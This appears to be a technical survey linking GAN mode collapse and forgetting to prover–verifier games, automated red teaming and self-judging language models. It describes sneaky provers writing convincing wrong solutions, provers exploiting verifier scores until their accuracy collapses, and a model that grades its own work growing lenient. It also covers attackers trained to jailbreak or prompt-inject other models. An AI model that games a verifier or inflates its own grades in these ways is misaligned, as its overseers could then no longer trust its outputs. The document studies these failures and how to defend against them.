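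In the runs without roles, where the prover trained on the verifier's score alone, the verifier also became harder to fool. But the pilot study found no significant change in how well people judged the solutions. The pilot was small and flawed, so this is weak evidence that these runs failed to help readers, but it is still a good reason to test human readers directly, even when the verifier appears to be improving.

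## Does mode collapse matter for a prover?

A generator that produces only one kind of convincing image has failed, because a GAN is supposed to reproduce the variety in its data. A helpful prover doesn't need to reproduce variety, so writing every solution in the same style probably does little harm. The sneaky prover is a bigger concern because its wrong solutions become the verifier's training data. If it makes only one kind of error, the verifier gets little training in catching the others. Nobody seems to have measured this narrowing in a prover–verifier game, but several recent experiments show it in language models trained to attack other models.

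### One cluster at a time

*Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated mode collapse on data simple enough to plot, points on a plane in eight tight Gaussian clusters arranged in a ring. A good generator would put an eighth of its points in each cluster, but the paper's standard GAN put nearly all of them in one cluster at a time. It moved from cluster to cluster as the discriminator learned to reject its points, and never spread them across the ring.

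This happens because each generator update treats the discriminator as fixed. Suppose the discriminator scores seven of the clusters 0.50 and the eighth 0.52. The generator gets its highest average score by putting every point in the eighth cluster. In general, the best generator for a fixed discriminator produces only the highest-scoring point, so Metz and colleagues describe every update as a partial collapse towards that point.

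Their remedy, called unrolling, simulates several future discriminator updates and computes the generator's loss after them. The generator's gradient passes back through the simulated updates, so it reflects how crowding into one cluster will lower the score there. With ten simulated updates, the generator quickly spread over the whole ring.

They also tested unrolling on StackedMNIST, the set of stacked digits with 1,000 kinds of image. With a discriminator a quarter of the generator's size, ten simulated updates raised the number of kinds produced from about 31 to 327. Doubling the discriminator's size helped more, giving 628 kinds without unrolling and 817 with it.

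### How much variety can a discriminator enforce?

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved that a discriminator of limited size can't guarantee variety. Suppose a generator produces only $m$ different images, drawn at random from the real distribution. If the discriminator has $p$ parameters and

$$m \ge \frac{c\,p\,\Delta^2 \log(L L_\phi\, p/\epsilon)}{\epsilon^2}$$

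then, with high probability, no discriminator of that size can distinguish the generator from the real distribution by more than $\epsilon$. Here $c$ is a constant, $\Delta$ bounds the size of the terms in the objective, $L$ limits how fast the discriminator's output changes with its weights, and $L_\phi$ limits how fast the objective changes with that output. Ignoring the logarithm, roughly $p/\epsilon^2$ images are enough.

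The proof works by counting discriminators. If a discriminator scores every image between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance that its average score on $m$ random images differs from its average over the full distribution by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$. For a million discriminators, the chance that at least one is off by that much is at most a million times this bound. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the result falls below 1 once $m$ is just over 2,900, so there must be a set of about 2,900 images on which every discriminator's average score is within 0.05 of its average over the full distribution. A network's weights can take infinitely many values, but networks with nearly equal weights give nearly equal scores, so it is enough to check a finite grid of weights. The size of that grid grows exponentially with $p$, which is why the number of images needed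 grows roughly in proportion to $p$.

Training the discriminator on more real images doesn't help, because the limit comes from the discriminator's size. But the theorem shows only that a generator with little variety can satisfy the discriminator, and real training might still produce a more varied one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which restates the theory, notes that the theory doesn't settle whether gradient-based training finds such an equilibrium or whether the generator covers every mode.

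### Counting outputs with the birthday paradox

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, checked whether real GANs have this problem. Nobody can look through every image a generator might produce, so they used the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, even though there are 365 days to choose from. If a generator has $N$ equally likely outputs, the chance of at least one duplicate among $s$ samples is about

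$$1 - e^{-s^2/2N}$$

If 400 samples contain a duplicate half the time, then $N$ is about $400^2/(2 \ln 2)$, or 115,000.

Arora and Zhang trained DCGAN, a widely used image GAN at the time, on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. A program picked out the 20 most similar pairs in each batch of generated images, and people checked those pairs for near-duplicates. Batches of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. Their simpler estimate, $s^2$ for a batch of size $s$, puts the number of distinct faces below 160,000, fewer than in the training set. ALI, a GAN with a different design, needed batches of about 1,000 to produce duplicates as often, which suggests up to a million distinct faces. When they varied the size of DCGAN's discriminator, the estimated variety grew almost in proportion to it before levelling off, much as the theorem suggests.

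The estimate can be far too low if some outputs are much more common than others. If one face makes up 10% of the output, 20 samples will probably contain it at least twice, however many other faces the generator can produce. Arora and Zhang point out that such an uneven generator would itself be a failure of training.

### Judging samples in groups

*Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) traces mode collapse to the way an ordinary discriminator evaluates each image separately. If the generator produces the same realistic picture of a cat a hundred times, the discriminator can't detect the repetition. Its gradients push all the generated images towards whatever currently looks most realistic, and nothing pushes them apart. Once the images are identical, they also get identical gradients, so they move together.

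Their remedy, minibatch discrimination, measures how close each image is to the others in its batch. One layer of the discriminator turns image $x_i$ into several rows of numbers, and the closeness of two images on row $b$ is

$$c_b(x_i, x_j) = e^{-\lVert M_{i,b} - M_{j,b} \rVert_1}$$

where $M_{i,b}$ is row $b$ for image $x_i$. This is 1 for identical rows and approaches 0 as they move apart. The discriminator adds up each image's closeness to the rest of the batch and uses the totals as extra inputs. It still gives every image its own score, but it can now reject one for being too similar to the others.

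*PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) uses a simpler method called packing. The discriminator takes two or more images at once, either all real or all generated, and gives the whole pack one score. The paper's example has real data spread evenly between 0 and 1 and two flawed generators. The first never produces a value below 0.2 and spreads its output evenly over the rest of the range. The second covers the whole range but produces values below 0.5 only 30% of the time.

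For single samples, both generators have a total variation distance of 0.2 from the data. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For pairs, the distance is 0.36 for the first generator and 0.24 for the second. The first generator never produces a pair with a value below 0.2, while $1 - 0.8^2 = 36\%$ of real pairs have one. Packing therefore penalises the generator with the missing region more heavily, whereas a discriminator that sees single samples would penalise both equally.

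The table gives the average number of clusters or kinds of image that each method produced.

| Method | Ring of 8 clusters | Grid of 25 clusters | 1,000 kinds of stacked digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | 6.3 | 17.3 | 78.9 |
| Minibatch discrimination | 4.3 | 23.8 | 24.5 |
| PacGAN with pairs | 7.9 | 23.8 | 1,000 |

The ordinary GAN did better on the ring here than in Metz and colleagues' experiment, so the severity of collapse depends on the set-up. Minibatch discrimination did well on the grid but worse than the ordinary GAN on the other two tests. Lin and colleagues found it very unstable on the digits, where it also made the discriminator about eleven times as large. Packing adds very few parameters, so the larger input layer is unlikely to explain its success. In a different set-up, with a discriminator a quarter of the generator's size, packing recovered only some of the 1,000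 kinds, about 485 with pairs and 667 with packs of four.

### Why source labels discourage overused features

A discriminator trained on source labels creates some pressure towards variety even when it judges samples one at a time. Damani and colleagues explain that it can exploit any feature that occurs "suspiciously often" in the model's output. In their story-writing experiment, they sampled 200 stories from each model and had GPT-5.5 label each one on 15 features, including genre, tone and pacing. After ordinary reinforcement learning on another model's preferences, more than half of the stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories. About 30% were overwritten or overly descriptive, compared with almost none from the other training methods.

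Suppose 10% of human stories and 50% of the model's stories are ominous, and the discriminator considers only tone. The formula for the optimal discriminator gives an ominous story a score of $0.1/(0.1+0.5)$, or 0.17, and any other story a score of $0.9/(0.9+0.5)$, or 0.64. The model can raise its reward by writing fewer ominous stories. If they become rarer than in the human data, the model can raise its reward by writing more of them, and the same reversal happens with cheating on Countdown.

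A judge trained on correctness labels doesn't penalize overuse of a correct method, because overuse doesn't make the method wrong. A preference model that compares stories one pair at a time has the same limitation, since it can score the ominous story higher every time, no matter how many the model has written. Packing wouldn't solve this for a verifier, because a pack of identical correct solutions is still correct.

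Damani and colleagues found that VARL's stories were more varied than those from ordinary reinforcement learning. They measured variety by the average entropy of the 15 features, which is high when a model uses many values of a feature about equally often. Ordinary reinforcement learning had the lowest entropy of the methods they compared and was furthest from the human mix of features. However, VARL's discriminator worked from descriptions that covered style and tone, which overlap with the measured features, so the result is weaker evidence about kinds of variety that the descriptions left out.

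*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* reports that training with GAR, whose discriminator learns partly from source labels, improved the reasoning model's accuracy with little loss of entropy. Average entropy over tokens fell only from 5.27% to 5.20%. It decreased on routine tokens but stayed high on the others, a pattern the paper calls selective entropy.

This is a good sign, but there is no matching entropy figure for ordinary reinforcement learning, so the discriminator may not be the reason the entropy held up. Token entropy is also a poor measure of variety in methods. A model could split its probability between "so" and "therefore" in every line and still solve every problem the same way.

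### A helpful prover can afford to repeat itself

Neither role in Kirchner and colleagues' game gets a reward for variety. The helpful prover loses no reward by always defining its quantities, writing an equation and solving it, as long as the method works. Readers might benefit from the familiar format.

Training probably pushes the prover towards this kind of repetition. For a reward $r(z)$ and a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best possible policy is

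$$\pi^*(z \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x)\, e^{r(z)/\beta}$$

Suppose the original model is equally likely to write either of two solutions, which earn rewards of 0.80 and 0.81. With a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.001$, which Kim and Lee used, the optimal policy writes the second about 22,000 times as often as the first ($e^{10}$). At $\beta = 0.1$, it writes the second only about 1.1 times as often. Real training stops well short of the optimum, but with a weak penalty even a trivial advantage in reward can eventually displace a good alternative. The long rounds against a fixed verifier add to this effect.

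Repetition can still cause two problems. During training, a prover needs varied attempts to learn to solve problems it usually gets wrong, and if it settles on one method too early, it may never find one that works. The verifier may also reject correct solutions written in a different style from the prover's. This wouldn't violate completeness, which covers only the helpful prover's solutions, but it would matter to a team that wanted to use the verifier on solutions by people or other models.

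### What a narrow sneaky prover leaves untested

The argument that mode collapse matters for the sneaky prover is an inference from how the game works. Suppose the verifier accepts three kinds of error: slips in long division, misread quantities and skipped steps. If division slips score slightly higher than the others, the sneaky prover does best to use them whenever it can. The verifier's next training set then contains many division slips and few of the other two errors. If 98% of the wrong solutions contain a division slip, a verifier that catches only those can still rank about 98% of its training pairs correctly.

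Training on more solutions from the same prover would make the verifier better at catching division slips, but not much better at catching other errors. The sneaky prover's reward could also fall sharply once the verifier learned to catch those slips, which would look like progress towards soundness. But a new attacker that happened to try misread quantities would still succeed quickly.

Several features of Kirchner and colleagues' training reduce this risk. The problems vary, and many give the prover no chance to make a division slip. The verifier's data include the initial prover's ordinary mistakes, which nobody selected for being convincing. Each round also starts with a fresh prover and a verifier trained on the earlier exploits, so the prover may find a different kind of error each time. But if it finds only one kind per round, five rounds would expose only about five kinds.

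Kirchner and colleagues describe the resulting verifier as "trained on diverse adversarial examples". Their main tests measure how subtle the errors are and how long an attack takes, but not how many kinds of error the sneaky prover makes. They also trained separate attackers with three different rewards. This partly checks whether the verifier can handle different kinds of error, since a verifier prepared for only one kind might have failed quickly against at least one attacker. But all three attackers learn by seeking a high score from the same verifier, so they could easily find the same weaknesses.

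### Do trained attackers become narrow?

The closest evidence comes from automated red teaming, in which one language model learns to write prompts that make another misbehave. The attacker resembles a sneaky prover because its reward usually depends only on success.

In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), an attacker and a defender train together with GRPO. The attacker often succeeded but tended to settle on a narrow set of framings. Common remedies that keep token choices more random did not make its attacks more diverse. One remedy, an adaptive entropy bonus, helped slightly but was hard to tune. The paper proposes rewarding new strategies instead, and suggests that more diverse attacks could help the defender handle unfamiliar ones.

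*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reproduced the narrowing in three runs. It measured diversity as the average distance between numerical representations of the attacks written for the same target behaviour.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity before training | 0.221 | 0.228 | 0.235 |
| Diversity after 24 updates | 0.143 | 0.137 | 0.143 |
| Successful attacks during training | 33.5% | 17.3% | 25.2% |

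In all three runs, diversity fell to a little over 60% of its starting level while attacks kept succeeding. The runs used the same set of behaviours, so the drop could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

A companion paper, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), examines possible causes of the attacker's loss of diversity. The attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 behaviours, and its reward depends only on whether each attack succeeds. One candidate cause is that the successful attacks are more alike than the full set, so reinforcing them makes later attacks more alike. A sneaky prover would have the same problem if the wrong solutions that fool the verifier were more alike than its wrong solutions in general.

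Retraining the target model can lead an attacker to find more kinds of attack. *Active Attacks* (2025) reports that earlier methods kept returning to a few easily found kinds, even when they included a reward for novelty. Its method adapts the target model during training, so attacks that used to work stop earning a reward. The attacker then found successful prompts in 6 of 11 hazard categories, while the earlier methods shown in the paper ended up in a single category. This supports the idea that retraining the verifier between rounds pushes the sneaky prover towards new errors, although the attacker still missed five categories.

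#### Does a wider attack make a better judge?

There is less evidence on this question than on whether attackers become narrow. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, study defences against malicious instructions hidden in the data that an AI agent reads. They argue that an attacker can keep reusing one successful approach, so generating more examples doesn't necessarily prepare the defender for other approaches. They give their attacker an extra reward for strategies that its earlier attacks don't cover.

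The defender trained on these examples kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%. It also learned to reason about whether its actions served the user's task, so we can't tell from these rates how much the wider range of attacks contributed. The defender trains after the attacker has finished, whereas a verifier and prover train in repeated rounds.

Research on reward models gives another reason to look for many kinds of weakness. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes training attackers to find poor responses that a reward model scores highly. The attacks worked on three leading reward models, and the weaknesses were different in each. Errors that fooled one verifier may therefore be a poor substitute for attacking the verifier a team intends to use.

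#### Rewarding a sneaky prover for variety

The obvious remedy is to give the sneaky prover a bonus when its error differs from others in the same batch or from earlier rounds. The bonus should depend on the kind of error, since rewarding unusual wording could produce the same division mistake in many styles. It should also apply only to wrong solutions that convince the verifier, or the prover could earn it with varied but unconvincing errors.

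Such a bonus might make training less reliable. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that a loss encouraging diverse attacks could help overall but sometimes made training collapse. In one case, adding this loss to the settings that had worked best without it left the attacker with an extremely low success rate, and the paper doesn't explain why.

Before adding a bonus, a team could measure whether it needs one. The birthday test would work on errors as well as faces. If batches of 20 convincing wrong solutions to the same problem contained a repeated error about half the time, the prover would have fewer than 300 different errors for that problem, assuming all were equally common. More directly, the team could remove one kind of error from the verifier's training data and then test how often the verifier accepted it. If the verifier still caught nearly all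 of these errors, a sneaky prover that made only a narrow range of errors would be much less of a concern.

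## Why does a judge fall again for errors it once caught?

A judge that trains only on its opponent's latest output is no longer trained to reject earlier output. As its weights change, it can start accepting errors it used to reject, and the opponent can return to them. This is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills while learning new ones. Replay, which keeps older output in the judge's training data, has helped both image GANs and language models. It should suit a verifier even better than a discriminator, because a wrong solution is still wrong after the prover stops writing it.

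### Round the ring and back

In *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018) trained a small GAN on eight clusters of points arranged in a ring. Metz and colleagues had seen a generator move from cluster to cluster on the same kind of data. At iteration 3,500, the discriminator classified the generator's points from iteration 3,000 as real, and the generator kept circling the ring. *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2018) shows a generator going all the way round and returning to its starting cluster.

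Both papers describe the discriminator as learning a series of tasks. The real data stay the same, but each new version of the generator creates a new task, and ordinary training includes no samples from earlier versions.

Thanh-Tung and Tran also tested this on handwritten digits. They kept some generated digits and recorded the discriminator's scores for them from iteration 10,000 to 200,000. In an ordinary GAN, the score for the same digit rose and fell as if at random. With a gradient penalty, the scores were much steadier and stayed below 0.5, so the discriminator kept rejecting the old fakes. Forgetting also depended on the network and the data. A convolutional network, the standard type for images, forgot less on photographs of faces than a simpler network did on digits, but it did badly on the more varied photographs of CIFAR-10.

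Missing data is only part of the explanation, because what the discriminator learns from the current fakes can also be wrong for the old ones. Thanh-Tung and Tran show this with the Dirac-GAN, in which the real data are all at 0. They give the discriminator a hidden layer so that its score can peak at 0 instead of always sloping one way. Suppose it has two hidden units that leave positive inputs unchanged and multiply negative ones by 0.1, and that no weight can exceed 1 in absolute value. The generator used to produce fakes at −1 and now produces them at 1.

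| Point | Score from the best discriminator for the current fake | Score from a discriminator that peaks at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (old fake) | 0.2 | −0.9 |
| 0 (real) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (current fake) | −2 | −0.9 |

The peaked discriminator rejects both fakes, but it scores the current fake only 0.9 below the real point. The sloping discriminator scores it 2 below, so training on the current fake alone favours the slope. The old fake then scores higher than the real data, and the generator moves back towards it. When Thanh-Tung and Tran added one old fake to the training data, the discriminator soon developed a peak at 0, and the generator's swings shrank to small fluctuations.

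### Keeping old fakes, or keeping old weights

Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2016) had already used replay for a practical problem in *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training*. They trained a network, the refiner, to make computer-drawn pictures of eyes look like photographs, so that the pictures could train software to estimate where a person is looking. They used replay because a discriminator that saw only the refiner's latest pictures could let it bring back artifacts it had stopped producing.

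To keep the discriminator from falling again for old errors, Shrivastava and colleagues use a history buffer, a fixed-size store of earlier refined pictures. Half of the generated pictures in each discriminator update come from the current refiner and half from the buffer. After each update, new pictures replace some of the stored ones at random. They reason that any picture the refiner has ever produced is a fake, so the discriminator should reject all of them. In a test with 1,000 judgements, people told refined pictures from real ones with 51.7% accuracy, which is hardly better than guessing. The buffer was one of several changes to the usual method, so this result can't be attributed to the buffer alone.

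Every old picture replayed to the judge takes the place of a current one. Thanh-Tung and Tran add that storing old fakes is inefficient for data such as images, because the number of samples needed to represent a distribution grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. But the judge may need only enough old fakes to keep rejecting the main kinds, rather than enough to represent everything each earlier generator produced.

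Liang and colleagues avoid storing samples by protecting the discriminator's weights. They adapt elastic weight consolidation, a method that adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta_i$ is a weight in the network, $\theta_i^*$ is its value at the end of an earlier task, $F_i$ estimates how much that task depended on the weight, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps important weights near their old values while the others can change freely.

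A discriminator is poor early in training, so a penalty that never faded could lock in its early mistakes. Liang and colleagues therefore multiply the importance of each earlier task by a discount every time a new task begins. With a discount of 0.9, a task from ten tasks ago counts about a third as much as the latest. They report better results on faces, small photographs and image captions, with little extra computation.

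Other remedies teach the discriminator something that stays useful as the generator changes. A gradient penalty encourages the discriminator's output to peak at each real sample, which helps against fakes on every side of that sample. Thanh-Tung and Tran also tried giving real images ten times as much weight in the discriminator's loss, because when the generator has collapsed, the discriminator can neglect real images far from the current fakes. On CIFAR-10, this raised the average Inception Score over ten runs from 2.05 to 3.38 and reduced its standard deviation from 0.91 to 0.08.

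### Replay for language-model critics

RARO trains a critic to tell an expert's answers from the policy's. It draws half of the critic's training comparisons from the current batch and half from a store of all the policy's past answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 41.3% on DeepMath with the store and 35.4% without it. Simple fine-tuning on the expert's answers scored 35.7%, so without the store the adversarial method lost its advantage over fine-tuning.

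*Escaping the Verifier* reports that, without replay, the critic's reward began to swing severely after about 300 steps. According to the paper, the policy was cycling through a fixed set of tricks, each of which fooled the critic for a while. Eventually the critic labeled every comparison a tie, and the policy stopped learning. The evaluation used the checkpoint that did best on validation problems, so the 35.4% probably comes from before this collapse and understates how badly the run ended.

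This looks a lot like the generator circling the ring, but RARO uses one network as both policy and critic, so training the policy could also have damaged the critic's skills. Replay would help with that too, since it gives the critic more varied practice. The paper doesn't separate the two effects.

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, tested replay on GAD, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's responses. They kept a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons between the teacher's and the student's responses to the same prompt. Half of each discriminator batch came from this pool, but the batch size didn't change, so replay gave the discriminator no extra training. The student still learned only from scores on its newest responses.

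They trained two students, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, and had three other language models grade the responses on four sets of prompts. Replay beat plain GAD in all 24 comparisons, with average gains of 1.0 to 2.0 points depending on the student and grader. The comparisons share prompts and responses, so they are far from independent. The gains are small, but not compared with the gains from plain GAD. With one grader, plain GAD raised the Qwen student's average from 48.1 to 48.7, and replay raised it to 49.9.

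Ma and colleagues also measured how often the discriminator scored the teacher's response above a fresh one from the student, just before each update. Guessing would give 50%. Over 748 updates, the discriminator's accuracy fell below 50% six times in plain GAD and once with replay. Its lowest accuracy was 41.4% without replay and 46.1% with it. These figures come from a single run of each method, and even without replay the dips affected fewer than one update in a hundred.

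The results are good evidence that replay helps, but weaker evidence that forgetting was the problem. The pool drops its oldest comparisons and covers only the last 16 steps, about 2% of the run, so it can't stop a student from returning to a trick it gave up 100 steps earlier. Shrivastava and colleagues replace samples at random, which keeps some of them for much longer. If their buffer also held 16 steps' worth of pictures, about 36% of the pictures from a given step would remain after 16 steps and 4% after 50.

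A short pool may help mainly by steadying the rewards. Ma and colleagues prove that replay reduces the average error in the reward if it removes more error from random variation than it adds through bias, but they assume this condition holds and don't measure it. A better test for forgetting would be to keep old student responses and check whether later discriminators still rank them below the teacher's. Ma and colleagues scored one fixed set of responses with the two final discriminators, but they report how well the two agreed (a rank correlation of 0.80), which doesn't show whether either had forgotten earlier errors.

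### How replay changes a discriminator's ideal score

A discriminator can also accept an old error without having forgotten anything. Ma and colleagues show that the ideal score for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$r^*(x,y)=\log\frac{\tau(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

where $\tau$ is the probability that the teacher writes $y$, and $q$ is its probability among the student responses in the discriminator's training data. The constant $c(x)$ doesn't affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt. As in the formula for the optimal discriminator, the best score depends on what the student has been writing.

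In their example, the teacher writes type A 80% of the time and type B 20% of the time, while the student currently does the reverse. Without replay, the ideal score for A is higher than the score for B by

$$\log\frac{0.8}{0.2}-\log\frac{0.2}{0.8}=\log 16\approx 2.77$$

Suppose the pool contains equal numbers of A and B and supplies half of the student responses. The discriminator then trains on a mixture with $0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.5=35\%$ A and 65% B, and the gap becomes

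$$\log\frac{0.8}{0.35}-\log\frac{0.2}{0.65}\approx 2.01$$

The discriminator still prefers A, but it reacts less strongly to the student's latest behaviour.

On its own, this smaller gap would make no difference to the student. GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, so in a group with one A and three Bs, the A gets an advantage of 1.73 and each B gets −0.58 with either gap. To affect the student, replay has to change the order of the scores or their relative spacing, which takes at least three different scores in a group.

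In another of Ma and colleagues' examples, a response can be a correct answer, a made-up answer or an unhelpful refusal, and the student suddenly switches from made-up answers to refusals. To put numbers on this, suppose the teacher gives 80% correct answers, 10% made-up answers and 10% refusals. The student now gives 30%, 1% and 69%, but the pool holds 30%, 60% and 10%. The table leaves out the constant.

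| Response | Ideal score without replay | Ideal score with half from the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Made-up answer | 2.30 | −1.12 |
| Refusal | −1.93 | −1.37 |

Without replay, made-up answers get the highest score, because the teacher now writes them ten times as often as the student does. The discriminator's estimate of who wrote the response is the best possible, so it hasn't forgotten anything here, but training on that estimate leads the student back to an error it had just stopped making. With replay, the correct answer scores highest again.

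But replay can also make the student overshoot the teacher. Suppose the student now matches the teacher, writing 80% A and 20% B, while the pool still contains 20% A and 80% B. An up-to-date discriminator would score the two types equally. But if half of the student responses used to train the discriminator come from the pool, those responses are 50% A and 50% B overall. A then scores 1.39 higher than B, and the student learns to write A more often than the teacher does. The error disappears once the pool matches the student's current output. That takes 16 steps with Ma and colleagues' pool but much longer with a store that keeps everything, as RARO's does.

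### Mixing rounds in prover–verifier games

In both language-model games described earlier, the verifier restarts from its original weights each round, so it learns about earlier errors only from the data. A penalty on changes to important weights, like the one Liang and colleagues use, would make no sense with this design.

Kirchner and colleagues give every earlier round the same share of the verifier's training data. Kim and Lee give each round twice the weight of the one before it. The table compares the two rules after four rounds of prover training, counting the initial model as round 0.

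| Source of the solutions | Equal shares | Doubling weights |
|---|---|---|
| Round 0 | 20% | 3% |
| Round 1 | 20% | 6% |
| Round 2 | 20% | 13% |
| Round 3 | 20% | 26% |
| Round 4 | 20% | 52% |

With doubling weights, the newest round always supplies slightly more than half of the data, close to the half that the GAN buffer, RARO, and Ma and colleagues reserve for current output. But old rounds fade quickly, and after ten rounds, round 0 would supply about one solution in 2,000. With equal shares, earlier rounds keep more influence, but the newest exploits would make up only 9% of the data after ten rounds.

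It is unknown which rule works better. Kim and Lee show results for only two rounds, where the difference is modest, and neither team reports a run without replay. Kirchner and colleagues treated the mixture as the main setting to tune, and chose it by checking whether the verifier became more robust over the rounds. This suggests the mixture matters, but it also means some of the improvement in their main run could come from choosing a setting that happened to produce it.

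Storage is less of a problem than it was for images. Kim and Lee save the written solutions from each round, so they have to generate new ones only from the latest models.

### Retraining on past exploits

Kirchner and colleagues' runs without roles show most simply what retraining on old exploits does. They call this scheme iterative goodharting, after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Training on the verifier's score alone can improve the prover's mathematics at first, but eventually the prover finds wrong solutions that score well, and its accuracy collapses.

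Each round ended when the prover's accuracy, averaged over the last 80 steps, fell below 20%. The researchers then collected solutions from checkpoints throughout the round, balanced them so that half were correct, and mixed them into the data for the next verifier. The new verifier therefore trained on early signs of an exploit as well as its finished form. The total number of solutions per problem stayed the same.

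The next collapse generally came later for verifiers ranging from a ten-thousandth of the prover's size to the same size as the prover, though with the verifier a thousandth of the prover's size, it sometimes came earlier again. The researchers had tuned the mixture at that size, so poor tuning is not an obvious explanation. The verifier may have forgotten old exploits, because each new round reduces their share of the mixture, but an unusually effective exploit or ordinary variation between runs could produce the same result.

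The protection only partly extended to other kinds of attack. When Kirchner and colleagues attacked these verifiers with sneaky provers trained on the two rewards that use roles, later verifiers were only sometimes harder to fool. Replay can preserve what the verifier learned from old exploits, but it doesn't supply examples of errors that no earlier prover made.

A longer delay also doesn't show whether the prover found a new trick or returned to an old one. To find out, a team could save the exploits from every round and score them with every later verifier, much as Thanh-Tung and Tran did with old digits. If the fifth verifier accepted exploits that the second had rejected, the mixture would need more old data. Neither Kirchner and colleagues nor Kim and Lee report this test, although it would need no new training.

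### A wrong solution stays wrong

A discriminator's source labels also stay true, because an old fake is always a fake. But the same kind of sample also occurs in the real data with the opposite label, so the best score depends on how common it is in each set, and replay changes those proportions. A correctness label, by contrast, depends only on the problem and the solution. The next table uses types A and B again, with A correct, B wrong, and half of the producer's samples coming from the pool.

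| Current mix (A/B) | Mix in the pool | Discriminator's ideal gap without replay | With replay | Ideal verifier, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20/80 | 50/50 | 2.77 | 2.01 | Accepts A, rejects B |
| 80/20 | 20/80 | 0 | 1.39 | Accepts A, rejects B |
| 80/20 | 80/20 | 0 | 0 | Accepts A, rejects B |

Replaying old errors changes only how often an ideal verifier trains on each one, so a team can keep wrong solutions from the first round indefinitely without teaching the verifier anything false. In a GAN, keeping old samples for a very long time would continue to penalise the generator for patterns it no longer produces.

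How often an error appears in the verifier's training data still matters, because a real verifier is small and its training favours common errors. And if the verifier can't check the mathematics, its best score depends on the mixture again. In the earlier example of a verifier that can detect only length, the best score for a long solution fell from 0.8 to 0.5 once the sneaky prover began writing long solutions. If half of the wrong solutions come from before that change, it falls only to 0.62. Replay makes this verifier slower to stop relying on length, but also slower to start again if the sneaky prover returns to short solutions.

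Mistakes in the labels also persist. If faulty reasoning happens to reach the right number, the solution is labeled correct in every round that reuses it. The solutions are stored as text, so a team that later gets a better checker could relabel the old ones before training the next verifier.

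## Which problems of provers and verifiers have no close GAN counterpart?

GAN research offers little guidance on three problems in prover training. A model that judges its own solutions can raise its reward by becoming more lenient. Correctness labels require known answers and usually cover only the final answer, not the steps. Training a prover to write solutions that a weak verifier can check seems to make it solve fewer problems. Researchers have proposed remedies for all three, but the evidence comes mostly from small models and short runs.

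### When the writer is also the judge

In the GANs described so far, the generator and discriminator have separate weights and opposing goals. If the discriminator starts accepting fakes, its loss rises and its next updates correct the mistake. A language model can play both roles, with one prompt for writing and another for judging, which removes the need for a second model. But because both roles share weights, an update meant to improve the writing also changes how the model judges.

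*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) studied this on prompts with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points and avoiding a certain word. Another model turns each prompt into a checklist, the judge answers yes or no for every item, and the reward grows with the share of items that pass. The evaluation used IFEval, which has 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check. When a 7-billion-parameter model trained as both prover and judge on its own verdicts, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 steps.

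A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model writes a good response with probability $g$. The judge accepts every good response, and accepts a bad one with probability $f$. The average reward is

$$R = g + (1-g)f$$

Its slope is $1-f$ with respect to $g$ and $1-g$ with respect to $f$. With $g = 0.3$ and $f = 0.2$, the slopes are 0.8 for better writing and 0.7 for more leniency, so both raise it at similar rates. Once $f$ reaches 0.9, the slope for better writing is only 0.1, while the slope for leniency is still 0.7. Dash and colleagues call the end state always-yes collapse, where the judge accepts nearly everything and there is almost no training signal to improve the writer.

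A prover trained against a separate, fixed verifier can exploit the errors that the verifier already accepts, but it can't make the verifier accept more of them. Another run in the paper supports this explanation. With a frozen copy of the original model as the verifier, the score after 200 steps was 73.83%, almost the same as at the start. The frozen verifier was too weak to improve the prover, but it did no harm. The comparison isn't exact, because the run that collapsed lasted twice as long.

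#### Restraining a lenient judge

Dash and colleagues add three safeguards. The judge votes several times on each item, which averages out some of the noise. The model also trains as a judge, both on examples with known labels and on its own recent responses, which take their labels from the votes. With eight votes, an item counts as a pass if it gets at least six yes votes and as a failure if it gets three or fewer, and the program leaves out the rest. The last safeguard is a penalty on yes votes for responses that failed at least one item. Together they give the objective

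$$J = J_{\text{writing}} + \lambda_v J_{\text{judging}} - \lambda_p J_{\text{yes votes}}$$

where $\lambda_v$ and $\lambda_p$ set the weights of the judge's training and the penalty.

The penalty is fairly crude. A response that meets four of five requirements fails overall, and the penalty then discourages the four correct yes verdicts as well. This may be why a smaller weight worked better in the 100-step runs below.

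| Training | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.89% |
| Known labels, three votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.77% |
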